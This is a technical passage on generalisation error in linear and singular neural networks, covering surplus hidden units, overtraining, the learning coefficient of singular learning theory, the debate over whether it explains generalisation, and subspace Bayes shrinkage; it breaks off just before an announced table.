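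Choosing any other set of H eigenvectors in the second step gives a saddle point. With five outputs and three hidden units, one of the ten possible choices gives the minimum and the other nine give saddles. Baldi and Hornik also showed that every critical point of lower rank is a saddle. Their result assumes invertible covariance matrices and distinct eigenvalues. Kawaguchi proved in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that every local minimum is also global in linear networks of any depth. But with two or more hidden layers, some saddles have no direction of negative curvature, which makes them harder for gradient descent to leave.

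### Surplus units fit the largest noise

Fukumizu (1999), in *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in Unidentifiable Cases*, proved that the expected error exceeds the classical value when the network has surplus units, and that it depends on the rank of the true map. For unit noise and inputs as above, the calculation begins with

Ĉ = C* + Z/√n

where C* is the true map and Z is an N × M matrix whose entries are, for large n, independent standard Gaussians. Choose coordinates in which C* is diagonal, with r nonzero entries. If these entries are much larger than 1/√n, the r largest components of Ĉ follow the true ones, with small errors. Those errors come from the noise in the first r rows and first r columns of Z. These contain r(M + N) − r² entries, each with an average square of 1.

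The rest of Z is a block of pure noise with N − r rows and M − r columns. The H − r surplus units fit the largest singular values of this block, γ₁ ≥ γ₂ ≥ …, because those reduce the training error most. Adding the two contributions and halving to convert squared error into nats gives

expected error ≈ (1/2n) [ r(M + N) − r² + E(γ₁² + … + γ²_{H−r}) ]

When r = H, the sum over γ is empty and the formula reduces to K/2n. For two inputs, two outputs, one hidden unit and a true map of zero, the average of γ₁² is 2 + π/2, or about 3.57. The classical count is 3, so the error is 19% higher than classical theory predicts.

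The excess arises because the fit selects the directions that capture the most noise. In an 80 × 80 noise matrix, a component has an average square of 1 if its input and output directions are fixed in advance. If only the output direction is fixed and the 80 input weights are free, the average is 80. If the fit selects both directions to capture as much noise as possible, the average is about 305. The classical value of 159 would be right if a nonzero true map determined the two directions and the fit only adjusted them slightly.

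### Wishart eigenvalues

The figure of 305 comes from random matrix theory. If Z is a p × m matrix of independent standard Gaussians, ZZᵀ is called a Wishart matrix, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of Z. These eigenvalues describe how much noise a regression can fit, even when n is not large. *On estimation in the reduced-rank regression with a large number of responses* (2014) states that the squared singular values of the output noise, once projected onto the predictors, have exactly the distribution of Wishart eigenvalues. Only the step from the training inputs to new ones requires the approximation for large n.

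For large matrices with p ≤ m, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Write α for p/m and divide each eigenvalue by m. The results then spread over the interval from x₋ = (1 − √α)² to x₊ = (1 + √α)² with density

√[(x − x₋)(x₊ − x)] / (2παx)

For a square matrix the interval runs from 0 to 4. With M = N = 80, H = 1 and r = 0, the largest eigenvalue should therefore be near 4 × 80 = 320. The finite-size correction from the Tracy–Widom law lowers its average to 318 − 1.21 × 10.8, or about 305. Since K = 159, the error is about 1.9 times the classical value. For larger square matrices the ratio approaches 2.

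The excess is smaller when H is close to the smaller of M and N, because the fit then has less freedom in which noise it leaves out. The network with 50 inputs, 30 outputs and 20 hidden units had a classical error of 0.0100 nats at n = 60,000. The formula gives about 0.0111 nats if the true map has rank 10 and 0.0115 if the map is zero, so the same network has a larger error when the true map is simpler. For the rank-10 map, using only 10 hidden units would reduce the error to 0.0058.

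A user who does not know r might choose H with a criterion such as AIC (Akaike's information criterion), which Amari and colleagues list, along with BIC and MDL, among the criteria that fail in singular models. AIC accepts extra parameters if twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds twice their number. In the 80 × 80 example, the threshold for adding a hidden unit to the zero map is 2 × 159 = 318. For pure noise, twice the gain is γ₁², which by the Tracy–Widom law exceeds 318 in about 17% of data sets. If the classical theory held, this would almost never happen.

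Nonlinear hidden units can fit even more noise. Fukumizu's *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks* compares the log-likelihood of the best fit with that of the true function, for networks with one input and tanh hidden units. As n grows, the difference settles to a fixed distribution in a linear network with surplus units, but in the tanh network it exceeds any fixed number with probability approaching 1. With at least two surplus units, it can grow at least as fast as a multiple of ln n. Two steep tanh units with opposite signs produce a bump over a short interval of inputs, and the noise in separate intervals is nearly independent. The largest of m independent standard Gaussians is about √(2 ln m), so the bump can fit ever larger noise as the number of available intervals grows. The argument needs steep units, and hence large weights. It concerns the fit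 to the training data and does not give a rate for the generalisation error.

### When to stop training

Continuous-time gradient descent reaches the maximum-likelihood solution of a linear network from almost every starting point. Stopping it before it converges gives a different estimate, which may have a lower generalisation error.

Baldi and Chauvin (1991), in *Temporal evolution of generalization during learning in linear networks*, analysed how validation error changes during training in linear networks with equal numbers of inputs and outputs. Under simple assumptions and with sufficiently small initial weights, they found that the validation error has a single minimum, and they derived bounds on the best time to stop training. With other initial weights and noise, the error can have several local minima, at most one per input, or long plateaus. Chauvin's earlier *Generalization Dynamics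 in LMS Trained Linear Networks* found that, in a simple linear case, validation error could also rise and fall within a computable range during extended training.

Fukumizu (1999), in *Learning in neural networks and an integrable system*, objected that Baldi and Chauvin's overtraining, a rise in generalisation error during training, occurs only if the training and validation data contain different amounts of noise. For example, if a single weight w must recover a signal of variance 1 from a copy with noise of variance ν, the expected error is (1 − w)² + νw², which is lowest at w = 1/(1 + ν). With ν = 0.25 in training and 1 in validation, training moves w from zero towards 0.8. The validation error falls to 0.50 at w = 0.5, then rises towards 0.68 as w approaches 0.8. If both data sets had ν = 0.25, both errors would be lowest at w = 0.8 and there would be no reason to stop early. Ham, Fleissner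 and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections on the Generalization of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, study the test error of a two-layer linear network on this kind of denoising task.

Fukumizu showed that surplus hidden units cause overtraining even when training and new data come from the same source. He trained linear networks with five inputs, three hidden units and five outputs on 100 examples, and averaged the error curves over 100 simulations. Overtraining was clear whenever the true map had rank below 3, and stronger for lower ranks, but there was no meaningful overtraining at rank 3. In networks with one input, two sigmoid hidden units and one output, generalisation error also rose during training if the true function was zero, but not if it needed both units.

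The proof for linear networks approximates gradient descent by a differential equation with an exact solution. Its main idea is easiest to follow for one component of the map. Let f be a singular value of Ĉ and s the strength that the network has so far given to that component. If the component's directions are already correct and its two layers have equal weights, then with learning rate η

ds/dt = 2ηn · s(f − s)

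Close to its final value, s approaches f at a rate proportional to nf. A component of the true map has an f that does not shrink with n, so it converges at a rate proportional to n. A surplus component has an f of order 1/√n, so its rate is only proportional to √n. For a period, therefore, the network has learned the true map but has not yet fitted the noise directions with the largest singular values. *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* (Fukumizu, 1998) describes this as a temporary shrinkage of the surplus components. Nakajima and Watanabe note that Bayesian estimation also has an advantage over maximum likelihood in unidentifiable models. It does not depend on stopping training at the right time.

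The proof relies on several conditions.

- The network has as many outputs as inputs and no more hidden units than inputs. It can represent the true map, and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance.
- The noise is independent across examples and outputs and has the same variance everywhere. It must be small enough, or n large enough, for the smallest nonzero singular value of the true map to be well above 1/√n.
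- The initial weights satisfy A(0)A(0)ᵀ = B(0)ᵀB(0), and both matrices have rank H. The equality only uses up some of the freedom in G, so it does not restrict the initial map, and training preserves it.
- The matrix B(0) + ĈA(0)ᵀ has rank H. This is almost always true if the initial weights do not depend on the data.

Unlike Baldi and Chauvin's result on a single minimum, the proof does not require small initial weights. Let g be √n times the gap between the smallest singular value of Ĉ that the network keeps and the largest that it drops. If r < H, the generalisation error rises while the training time t satisfies

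1/(η√n · g) ≪ t ≪ ln(√n)/(η√n · g)

The two ends differ by a factor of ln √n, which is only 2.3 for 100 examples and 5.5 for 60,000. The proof needs t to be far from both ends, so it strictly applies only to enormous data sets. The evidence for overtraining at practical sample sizes comes from the simulations. In some runs the error also fell slightly at the end, but too little to affect the average curve.

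All of Fukumizu's calculations for linear networks assume many more examples than weights. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky, 2020) covers the case where the number of weights is similar to the number of examples or larger. It uses random matrix theory and exact solutions of linear models to calculate the average error during gradient descent.

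## Bayesian learning in linear networks and the learning coefficient

Surplus hidden units do much less harm in Bayesian estimation than in maximum likelihood, where they raise the error by fitting noise. For the network with 80 inputs, 80 outputs and one hidden unit, the classical theory predicts an error of 79.5/n nats. When the true map is zero, maximum likelihood has an error of about 152/n, but the Bayesian prediction has an error of only about 40/n.

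Maximum likelihood uses the single weight setting that best fits the noise, whereas Bayesian prediction averages over the posterior. If the 80 output weights are close to zero, the network is close to the true map whatever its 80 input weights are, and the same holds with the two sets swapped. Much of the posterior therefore covers weight settings that are nearly right, and their small errors partly cancel. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe built on algebraic geometry, measures this effect with a number called the learning coefficient.

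### Measuring the weights close to the truth

Let KL(w) be the divergence from the true distribution to the model with weights w, and let V(t) be the prior probability of the weights with KL(w) < t. For small t,

V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (ln 1/t)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A smaller λ means that more of the prior lies close to the truth. Halving t divides the volume by about 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify weights that are twice as good.

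In a regular model with d parameters, KL(w) rises quadratically in every direction, so the weights with KL(w) < t fill an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √t. Its volume is proportional to t^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1.

Now take the smallest linear network, y = abx, with a true value of zero, an input of variance 1 and unit noise. Here KL = a²b²/2, so KL < t means |ab| < s, where s = √(2t). If the prior spreads a and b evenly between −1 and 1, the probability of this is

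s(1 + ln 1/s) = √(2t) · [1 + ½ ln(1/2t)]

So λ = ½ and m = 2, whereas a regular model with two free parameters would have λ = 1. For s = 0.01, the near-optimal weights make up 5.6% of the prior, compared with 1% for the ordinary regression y = cx with c spread over the same range. If the true product were 0.5, only 0.7% of the prior would have a product within 0.01 of it.

A second definition of the learning coefficient λ is easier to calculate with. *Learning under Singularity* (Liu and Suzuki, 2024) uses the function ζ(z) = ∫ KL(w)^z φ(w) dw, where φ is the prior density. As z decreases from zero, the integral first diverges at z = −λ. This is the largest pole of ζ, and m is its order. For y = abx, the integral splits into two equal factors and equals 2^(−z)/(2z + 1)², which has a double pole at −½, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

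Usually the integral does not split so easily and one has to change coordinates first. With two inputs and one hidden unit, y = b(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂) and KL = b²(a₁² + a₂²)/2. Substituting a₁ = u and a₂ = uv gives

KL = b²u²(1 + v²)/2

and the volume element gains a factor of |u|. The divergence is now a product of powers, times a factor that is never zero. A variable with power 2k in the divergence and power h in the volume element contributes the ratio (h + 1)/2k. The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of variables that attain it. Here b gives ½ and u gives 1, so λ = ½, whereas half the essential dimension is 1. A theorem of Hironaka's guarantees that suitable substitutions exist for any analytic function, but finding them can be very hard.

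### Free energy and generalisation error

Watanabe proved two formulas that hold for regular and singular models alike. Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, set them out. The first concerns the free energy F, the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood:

F = nSₙ + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a term that stays bounded

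Here nSₙ is the negative log-likelihood of the data under the true distribution. The other terms follow roughly from the volume V. With n examples, weights keep substantial posterior probability only if KL(w) is below about 1/n. The marginal likelihood is then about V(1/n) times the likelihood under the true distribution, and −ln V(1/n) is λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n plus a constant. In a regular model this penalty is (d/2) ln n, as in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

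The second formula gives the expected generalisation error:

E[error] = λ/n − (m − 1)/(n ln n) + smaller terms

The formula for the expected error follows from the formula for the free energy by subtraction. The predictive probability of example n + 1 is the marginal likelihood of n + 1 examples divided by that of n. The expected error is therefore the increase in expected free energy from one more example, minus the part due to randomness in the data. Since ln(n + 1) − ln n ≈ 1/n, the λ ln n term in the free energy gives a leading term of λ/n in the error. The multiplicity matters little when λ is large, but for y = abx with 60,000 examples it lowers the error by 18%.

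These results assume that the examples are independent, the model can represent the truth, KL(w) is analytic and the prior is positive at the correct weights. If the prior is positive there, its shape does not affect λ and changes only the bounded term in the free energy.

### One hidden layer

Aoyagi and Watanabe found λ for every linear network with one hidden layer in 2005. As Liu and Suzuki and Hayashi and Sawada restate it, the main case requires that none of M + r, N + r and H + r exceeds the sum of the other two among M, N and H (so M + r ≤ N + H, for example). Then

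λ = [2(H + r)(M + N) − (M − N)² − (H + r)²] / 8

with m = 1 if M + N + H + r is even. If that sum is odd, λ is larger by 1/8 and m = 2. There are three other cases:

- if M + r > N + H, then λ = [HN + r(M − H)]/2
- if N + r > M + H, then λ = [HM + r(N − H)]/2
- if H + r > M + N, then λ = MN/2

In all three, m = 1. When r = H the result is K/2, the classical value.

For M = 50, N = 30, H = 20 and r = 0, the formula gives λ = (3,200 − 400 − 400)/8 = 300, half the classical 600. Counting weights explains this value. Setting the 600 weights of B to zero gives the true map whatever the 1,000 weights of A are. A general inequality of Watanabe's, quoted in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, gives λ ≤ d₁/2 if fixing d₁ of the parameters is enough to reproduce the truth. Here d₁ = 600, so λ ≤ 300, and Aoyagi and Watanabe's result shows that λ equals this bound.

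The table compares expected errors for this network at n = 60,000, using the leading term for the Bayesian error.

| Rank of true map | λ | Bayesian error (nats) | Maximum-likelihood error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.0050 | 0.0115 |
| 10 | 450 | 0.0075 | 0.0111 |
| 20 | 600 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

A simpler true map lowers the Bayesian error and raises the maximum-likelihood error. Surplus units still raise the Bayesian error, though. If the true rank is 10, a network with only 10 hidden units has λ = 350 and an error of 0.0058. Its free energy is lower than that of the 20-unit network by about 100 × ln 60,000 = 1,100 nats, so its marginal likelihood is much higher. BIC would put the difference at 2,750 nats and so penalises the extra units 2.5 times as much as it should. Replacing its d/2 with λ would correct this, but as *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013)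 points out, λ depends on the rank that one is trying to find.

The saving also depends on the hidden units being unobserved. Hayashi and Sawada analysed "concept bottleneck" networks, whose training data include a target value for each hidden unit, such as a doctor's finding on an X-ray. These data determine both matrices, so the model is regular and λ = H(M + N)/2 whatever the true rank. For the same layer widths, λ is 800, although the error now includes mistakes about the concepts as well as the outputs.

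### Any number of linear layers

In 2024, Aoyagi extended the result to any number of linear layers. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) restates the formula, which takes a few steps to apply.

1. Subtract r from the width of every layer, including the input and output layers, to get the excess widths.
2. Select the ℓ + 1 smallest excess widths, choosing ℓ so that each selected width is at most Σ/ℓ and every other one is larger, where Σ is the sum of the selected widths.
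3. Let Q be the sum of the squares of the selected widths and a the remainder when Σ is divided by ℓ. Then

λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + Σ²/4ℓ − Q/4 + a(ℓ − a)/4ℓ

and m = a(ℓ − a) + 1.

Suppose we add a second hidden layer of 20 units to the example, so that the widths are 50, 20, 20 and 30, with r = 0. The selected widths are 20, 20 and 30, which gives ℓ = 2, Σ = 70, Q = 1,700 and a = 0. The input width of 50 is excluded because it exceeds Σ/ℓ = 35. Then λ = 4,900/8 − 1,700/4 = 187.5, and the expected error at n = 60,000 falls from 0.0050 to 0.0031 nats.

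*Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) gives a simpler description of the result. For a linear network of any depth, λ is half the codimension of the set of correct weights, where the codimension is the smallest number of independent conditions that make the matrices multiply to the true map. With one hidden layer, the way to make the product zero with the fewest conditions is to set all 600 weights of B to zero. With two hidden layers, the conditions can be split between matrices. Restricting the middle 20 × 20 matrix to rank 5 takes 15² = 225 conditions, and making the last matrix cancel the 5 remaining directions takes 5 × 30 = 150. The total is 375, so λ is 187.5.

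Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi also proved that, when the true map is zero, the order of the layer widths does not affect λ. A network with 20 inputs, 50 hidden units and 30 outputs has 2,500 weights instead of 1,600, but its λ is also 300.

Adding more hidden layers of 20 units lowers λ further, to 150 with three hidden layers and 105 with 21 or more. The extra layers change how much of the prior lies close to each map, because a product of many matrices can be nearly zero in more ways. They do this without changing which maps the network can compute, since the narrowest width is still 20. If the true map has rank 20, the hidden layers have no excess width, and λ is 600 at every depth.

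### Nonlinear activations

For analytic functions, λ is at most half the codimension. Linear networks reach this limit, which is why Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call them "mildly singular". Even a small nonlinear network can fall below it. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) considers y = b(ax)^q, which is the network y = abx with a power q ≥ 2 as its activation. If the true function is zero, λ = 1/(2q). For q = 2 this is ¼, half the value for the linear network, because when a is small, a² is much smaller.

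Graziani's main result covers polynomial networks of any depth whose true function needs every hidden unit. Let d be the number of weights minus the number of directions in which rescaling the weights leaves the function unchanged. If small changes in the weights can move the function in d independent directions at every setting of the weights that gives the true function, then λ = d/2. If they can move it in only ρ < d independent directions at some such setting inside the permitted range, then λ is at most (d + ρ)/4. A place where the set of functions merely crosses itself does not lower λ.

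Aoyagi's 2025 paper studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. A ReLU network is linear within each region of input space where the same units are active. Aoyagi first removes hidden units that are inactive on all inputs, such as one that computes max(0, −x₁ − x₂ − 1) when x₁ and x₂ are never negative. Aoyagi then divides the remaining units into groups, applies the formula for linear networks to each group, with one extra input for the biases, and adds up the results. Using this theorem requires knowing the groups and the rank within each, both of which depend on the true function. The theorem does not extend to a second hidden layer.

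*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, August 2026) gives an exact method for computing the learning coefficient λ of any two-parameter model with a polynomial divergence. The algorithm plots the exponents of each term as a point, so a²b² becomes (2, 2). It attaches a quadrant extending up and to the right to each point, then takes the convex hull of the quadrants. If the diagonal enters this region at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ. For a²b² this gives ½, and for a⁴b² the diagonal enters at (4, 4), which gives Graziani's ¼.

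The diagram can give the wrong λ if the coordinates are unsuitable. For (a − b)², the terms lie at (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), which gives λ = 1. Substituting c = a − b leaves only the term c², which gives the correct value of ½. Earlier versions of the method could keep making such substitutions forever. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues identified when this happens, handled those cases separately and proved a limit on the number of steps. Using polynomial networks that repeat the same two weights in every layer, they found that λ can fall as depth increases, as it does in linear networks.

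### Estimates for large networks

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large nonlinear network, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They usually estimate a local learning coefficient, which applies the volume definition only to weights near one trained setting. The global λ is the smallest of the local values over all correct settings.

The method relies on a consequence of the volume law. Suppose we sample weights with probability proportional to φ(w)e^(−nβKL(w)), where β sets how strongly the data affect the sampling. If V(t) is proportional to t^λ, the average of n·KL(w) over the samples is λ/β. Watanabe's criterion WBIC chooses β = 1/ln n, so the total loss on the n examples, averaged over the samples, exceeds the total loss at the best weights by about λ ln n. Dividing this excess by ln n gives an estimate of λ. Because this β is small, the excess is large compared with the random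 variation in the data.

In large networks, the sampler is a modified form of training. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe the version Lau and colleagues introduced, which takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise to each step. It has worked well in experiments, but no theorem guarantees that the samples converge to the right distribution. Tuning its settings also takes a lot of work without known values of λ to compare against.

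Linear networks provide exact values of λ against which estimates can be checked. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) compared sampled errors with theory in networks with six inputs and six outputs, and *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) used reduced-rank regression for its tests because the exact answers are known. Liu and Suzuki estimated λ as 6.33 for a network whose true λ is 6. Their estimator compares two values of β, and its random error shrinks only like 1/√(ln n), so halving it requires raising n to the fourth power. For deep networks, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi report that Lau and colleagues calibrated their estimator against Aoyagi's formula.

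This is a fair but easy test of the sampler. In every linear network, λ equals half a codimension, so success there does not show that the estimator is accurate for functions like b(ax)², where λ is smaller than half the codimension.

### Whether a small λ explains generalisation

Joar Skalse argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. In Skalse's example, a network with 500,000 weights can learn to classify handwritten digits from 50,000 images, although it could also fit those images while getting almost all new ones wrong. Something must make training favour the functions that generalise. Advocates of singular learning theory had proposed that the posterior concentrates where the learning coefficient λ is small, that a small λ means few effective parameters, and that functions with few effective parameters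 are simple and generalise well.

Skalse accepts the first step but rejects the inference from a small λ to a simple function. The counterexample in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* is a learner that fits polynomials of degree four with 15 weights. Each of the five coefficients is a product of a different number of weights, from one to five. The constant 1 and the curve x⁴ both fit the single data point (1, 1). Skalse arranges the products so that more directions in weight space leave x⁴ unchanged, which biases the learner towards x⁴, the more complicated function.

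Once there are enough data to identify the true polynomial, λ is 5/2 for every polynomial this learner can represent, and only the multiplicity m differs. If the constant term has five weights and the x⁴ coefficient has one, m is 11 when the truth is x⁴ and 7 when it is a nonzero constant. If the coefficients are powers of weights instead of products, λ can differ too. The learner y = u³ + vx has λ = 1 if the truth is the constant 1, and λ = ⅔ if the truth is the line y = x. For y = u + v³x the two values are swapped, although both learners can represent the same straight lines. So λ measures how easily a particular parametrisation represents a function, and Skalse is right that this need not match any general notion of simplicity.

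Skalse concluded that the theory "abstracts away" from both the prior and the map from weights to functions, and so misses what determines generalisation. Foré replied in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and that map, which is why the counterexample behaves as it does. He added that an error of about λ/n is a real result about average performance, whereas VC theory covers the worst case. Both points are correct, but they do not show that the theory explains why neural networks generalise. Calculating λ requires knowing the map and the true distribution, and the general theory does not imply that λ will be small for neural networks on real data.

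Daniel Murfet, a researcher in singular learning theory whom Skalse credits with clarifying the argument, distinguished the question of how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people give them. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering the first, because λ can be far below d/2, but agreed that it does not answer the second. The general limit λ ≤ d/2 does not help, because for 500,000 weights and 50,000 examples it allows an error of 5 nats, while guessing evenly among ten digits gives an error of only 2.3 nats.

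Murfet claimed that the theory narrows the problem. For a single setting of the weights drawn from the posterior, the expected loss is approximately L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is the lowest loss the model can attain locally, λ is the learning coefficient, ν measures how much the fit to the data varies across the posterior, and n is the number of training examples. The remaining task is to explain why L₀, λ and ν are all small for neural networks. Skalse accepted this but thought it more promising to study the map from weights to functions directly. In Skalse's account, random weights are exponentially more likely to produce functions with short descriptions, and gradient descent behaves roughly like drawing weights at random from those that fit the data.

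Several commenters doubted that the polynomial example resembles a neural network. One described a network with four hidden units learning from data generated by a network with three. Many weight settings cancel the spare unit's effect, so λ is lower than it would be if the data required all four units. For linear networks, it has been proved that λ is lower when the true rank is lower. For example, λ is 300, 450 and 600 for true ranks of 0, 10 and 20. Skalse replied that the argument assumes the world resembles a small network. This assumption is about which functions occur in practice, so no theorem about λ can establish it.

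### Whether n is large enough

Skalse also objected to the large-sample limit. With unlimited data, any class of finite VC dimension generalises, so in Skalse's view a theory of that limit explains a case that is no longer mysterious. This objection is separate from the one about the prior, because a formula that was exact for every n would answer it but leave open why the prior suits real problems.

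One of Skalse's examples is the points where valleys of low loss cross, which according to the theory eventually dominate the posterior. The network y = abx shows how slowly that can happen. Since n examples determine the product ab to within about 1/√n, ten thousand examples correspond to |ab| < 0.01. Only 18% of the weights in that region have both |a| and |b| below 0.1. With a trillion examples, the region shrinks to |ab| < 0.000001, and the share rises to 69%.

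*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* develops the objection further, using a two-layer linear network. The theory gives a lower λ only if some singular values of the true map are exactly zero, and almost any small disturbance makes them nonzero. Suppose ten of the 20 singular values in the running example are large and the other ten are 0.001. The rank is 20, so the error approaches 600/n as n grows. At n = 60,000, however, there is too little data to distinguish 0.001 from zero, and the error is close to 450/n, the value for rank 10. The 600/n figure becomes accurate only when n is much larger than 1/0.001², or one million.

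A clear gap between large and small singular values lets one choose the appropriate rank for a given n, but weight matrices in trained networks often have no such gap. Their singular values fall off roughly as i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. The post reports that treating the small values of such a matrix as zero gives the wrong dependence of the free energy on n. Its second example is networks that learn modular addition, where a different approximation predicts the free energy well, but the leading term is not a rational number, whereas λ must be rational.

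The same post accepts that the sampling experiments measure something real about trained networks, and disputes only that singularities explain the measurements. A commenter on Skalse's post considered the validity of the limit an empirical question, and reported that the free-energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in toy models. The commenter thought it was still unknown whether the formula works as well for large language models.

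## Treating one layer's weights as hyperparameters

Averaging over the posterior of all the weights usually takes a long sampling run. In 2005 Nakajima and Watanabe analysed a method for networks with one hidden layer that needs less computation, which they call subspace Bayes. It integrates over the weights of one layer and chooses the weights of the other by maximising the marginal likelihood. In a linear network this amounts to taking the least-squares fit and shrinking each singular component by a factor that depends on how large the component is relative to the noise. The resulting error is often close to that of full Bayesian estimation, but it can exceed the classical value K/2n.

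### Empirical Bayes with many unknowns

Empirical Bayes works better when many unknowns share a prior than when a prior variance is fitted to a single average, as in the example with one weight, because one average provides very little data. *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (Koenker and Gu, 2024) retells an example by the statistician Herbert Robbins, who introduced the method in the 1950s. Each of many unknowns is either −1 or 1, and we observe each one with Gaussian noise of variance 1. If we guess each unknown from the sign of its observation, we get 15.9% of the unknowns wrong. But if three quarters of the unknowns are 1, the observations average about 0.5, and we can estimate the proportion, and therefore the prior, from that average. We then do better by guessing 1 whenever an observation exceeds −0.549, which lowers the error rate by about a fifth.

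The same idea leads to the James–Stein estimator, published in 1961. Suppose we observe X₁, …, X_k, each with noise of variance 1, and want to estimate their k means. Maximum likelihood uses the observations as they are, for a total expected squared error of k. If the means came from a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ², the Bayesian estimate would multiply every observation by 1 − 1/(1 + τ²). We do not know τ², but Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, point out that (k − 2)/‖X‖² has an average of exactly 1/(1 + τ²). Substituting it gives the James–Stein estimate:

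(1 − (k − 2)/‖X‖²) X

With three or more means, this estimator has a lower total expected error than maximum likelihood whatever the means are, even if they were not drawn from a prior. For 50 means that are all zero, its total expected error is 2, compared with 50 for maximum likelihood. If the squares of the 50 means sum to 50, its error is at most 26.5.

When ‖X‖² is below k − 2, the factor is negative and reverses the sign of every estimate. The positive-part version replaces a negative factor with zero, which lowers the expected error further. Another way to choose τ² is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which gives 1 + τ² = ‖X‖²/k, or τ² = 0 if ‖X‖² is below k. The estimate is then the positive-part one with k in place of k − 2.

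Efron and Morris tested the James–Stein estimator on the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 turns at bat in 1970, using it to predict the rest of the season. They rescaled the averages so that the noise had variance close to 1, and shrank towards the players' mean instead of zero. The estimator kept 21% of each player's distance from the mean. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the estimate improved for 15 of the 18 players. It got worse for Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter. His early average was .400, the estimator predicted .290, and he went on to hit .346. The guarantee covers only the total error, and the expected error for a single mean can be up to about k/4 times that of maximum likelihood. With uncorrelated inputs, the squared error of a network's output is the sum of the squared errors in all the entries of BA, so the total is what matters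 for its predictions.

### Integrating out one layer

Suppose the linear network y = BAx has unit noise, and its training inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance. The data then affect the likelihood only through the least-squares matrix Ĉ, whose entries equal those of BA plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1/n. Each entry of A has an independent standard Gaussian prior, while the NH entries of B are hyperparameters with no prior. Maximising the marginal likelihood over B then takes four steps.

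1. The likelihood splits into components. Rotating the hidden units does not change the prior on A, so we can choose a rotation that makes the columns of B perpendicular to one another. Let one column have length β and direction u. Projecting Ĉ onto u gives a vector of M entries, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance β² + 1/n. The β² comes from that hidden unit's input weights, which we have integrated out, and the 1/n from noise. The projections onto different columns are independent, so the log marginal likelihood is a sum with one term per hidden unit.
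2. Each term has a closed form. If the projected vector has length γ, its negative log marginal likelihood is, up to a constant, ½[M ln(β² + 1/n) + γ²/(β² + 1/n)]. This is smallest at β² + 1/n = γ²/M.
3. Since β² cannot be negative, that solution exists only if nγ² > M. Below this threshold the expression increases as soon as β moves away from zero, so the best choice is β = 0, which switches the unit off.
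4. A unit above the threshold raises the log marginal likelihood by (M/2)(q − 1 − ln q), where q = nγ²/M. This grows faster and faster with q, so it pays to put as much as possible into a few directions. The best directions are the singular vectors of Ĉ with the H largest singular values, the same ones that maximum likelihood keeps.

With B now fixed, the posterior mean of the input weights follows from ordinary Bayesian regression. It multiplies the component by β²/(β² + 1/n), which equals 1 − M/(nγ²). If we instead integrate out the output weights B and treat A as the hyperparameters, the same argument gives N in place of M. In general, subspace Bayes multiplies a component with singular value γ by

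1 − S/(nγ²) if nγ² > S, and by 0 otherwise

where the degree of shrinkage S is the number of integrated weights attached to each hidden unit: M for the input layer and N for the output layer.

With S = 50, a component with nγ² = 80 keeps 1 − 50/80 = 37.5% of its size, one with nγ² = 5,000 keeps 99%, and one with nγ² = 40 becomes zero. The calculation requires an ordinary regression, a singular value decomposition, and one division per component.

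This is the positive-part estimator with k = S, the constant that maximum marginal likelihood gives. The length β plays the role of the prior's standard deviation τ, which is why a layer's weights can be called hyperparameters. *Bayesian Global-Local Regularization* (2025) notes that James and Stein's original rule applies a single multiplier to all coordinates, based on their total squared length. But subspace Bayes gives each singular component its own multiplier, so a strong component does not reduce the shrinkage of a weak one. Nakajima and Watanabe proved the equivalence for large n. The four steps hold at any n if the inputs are exactly uncorrelated over the training set.

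### The generalisation coefficient

When n is large, a component of the true map has an nγ² far above S, so its factor is close to 1 and it contributes the same error as in maximum likelihood. The method makes a difference in the H − r surplus components, which contain only noise. For these, nγ² is one of the Wishart eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … of a noise matrix with N − r rows and M − r columns. Shrinkage leaves a squared error of (μ − S)²/μ instead of μ, or nothing if μ is below S. The generalisation coefficient is therefore

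λ = ½ [ r(M + N) − r² + E Σ (μₕ − S)²/μₕ ]

where the sum covers those of the H − r largest eigenvalues that exceed S. Setting S = 0 gives back the formula for maximum likelihood.

The next table applies this to the network with 50 inputs, 30 outputs and 20 hidden units. It gives expected errors in nats at n = 60,000. The Wishart averages come from the Marchenko–Pastur law, with a small correction for finite size.

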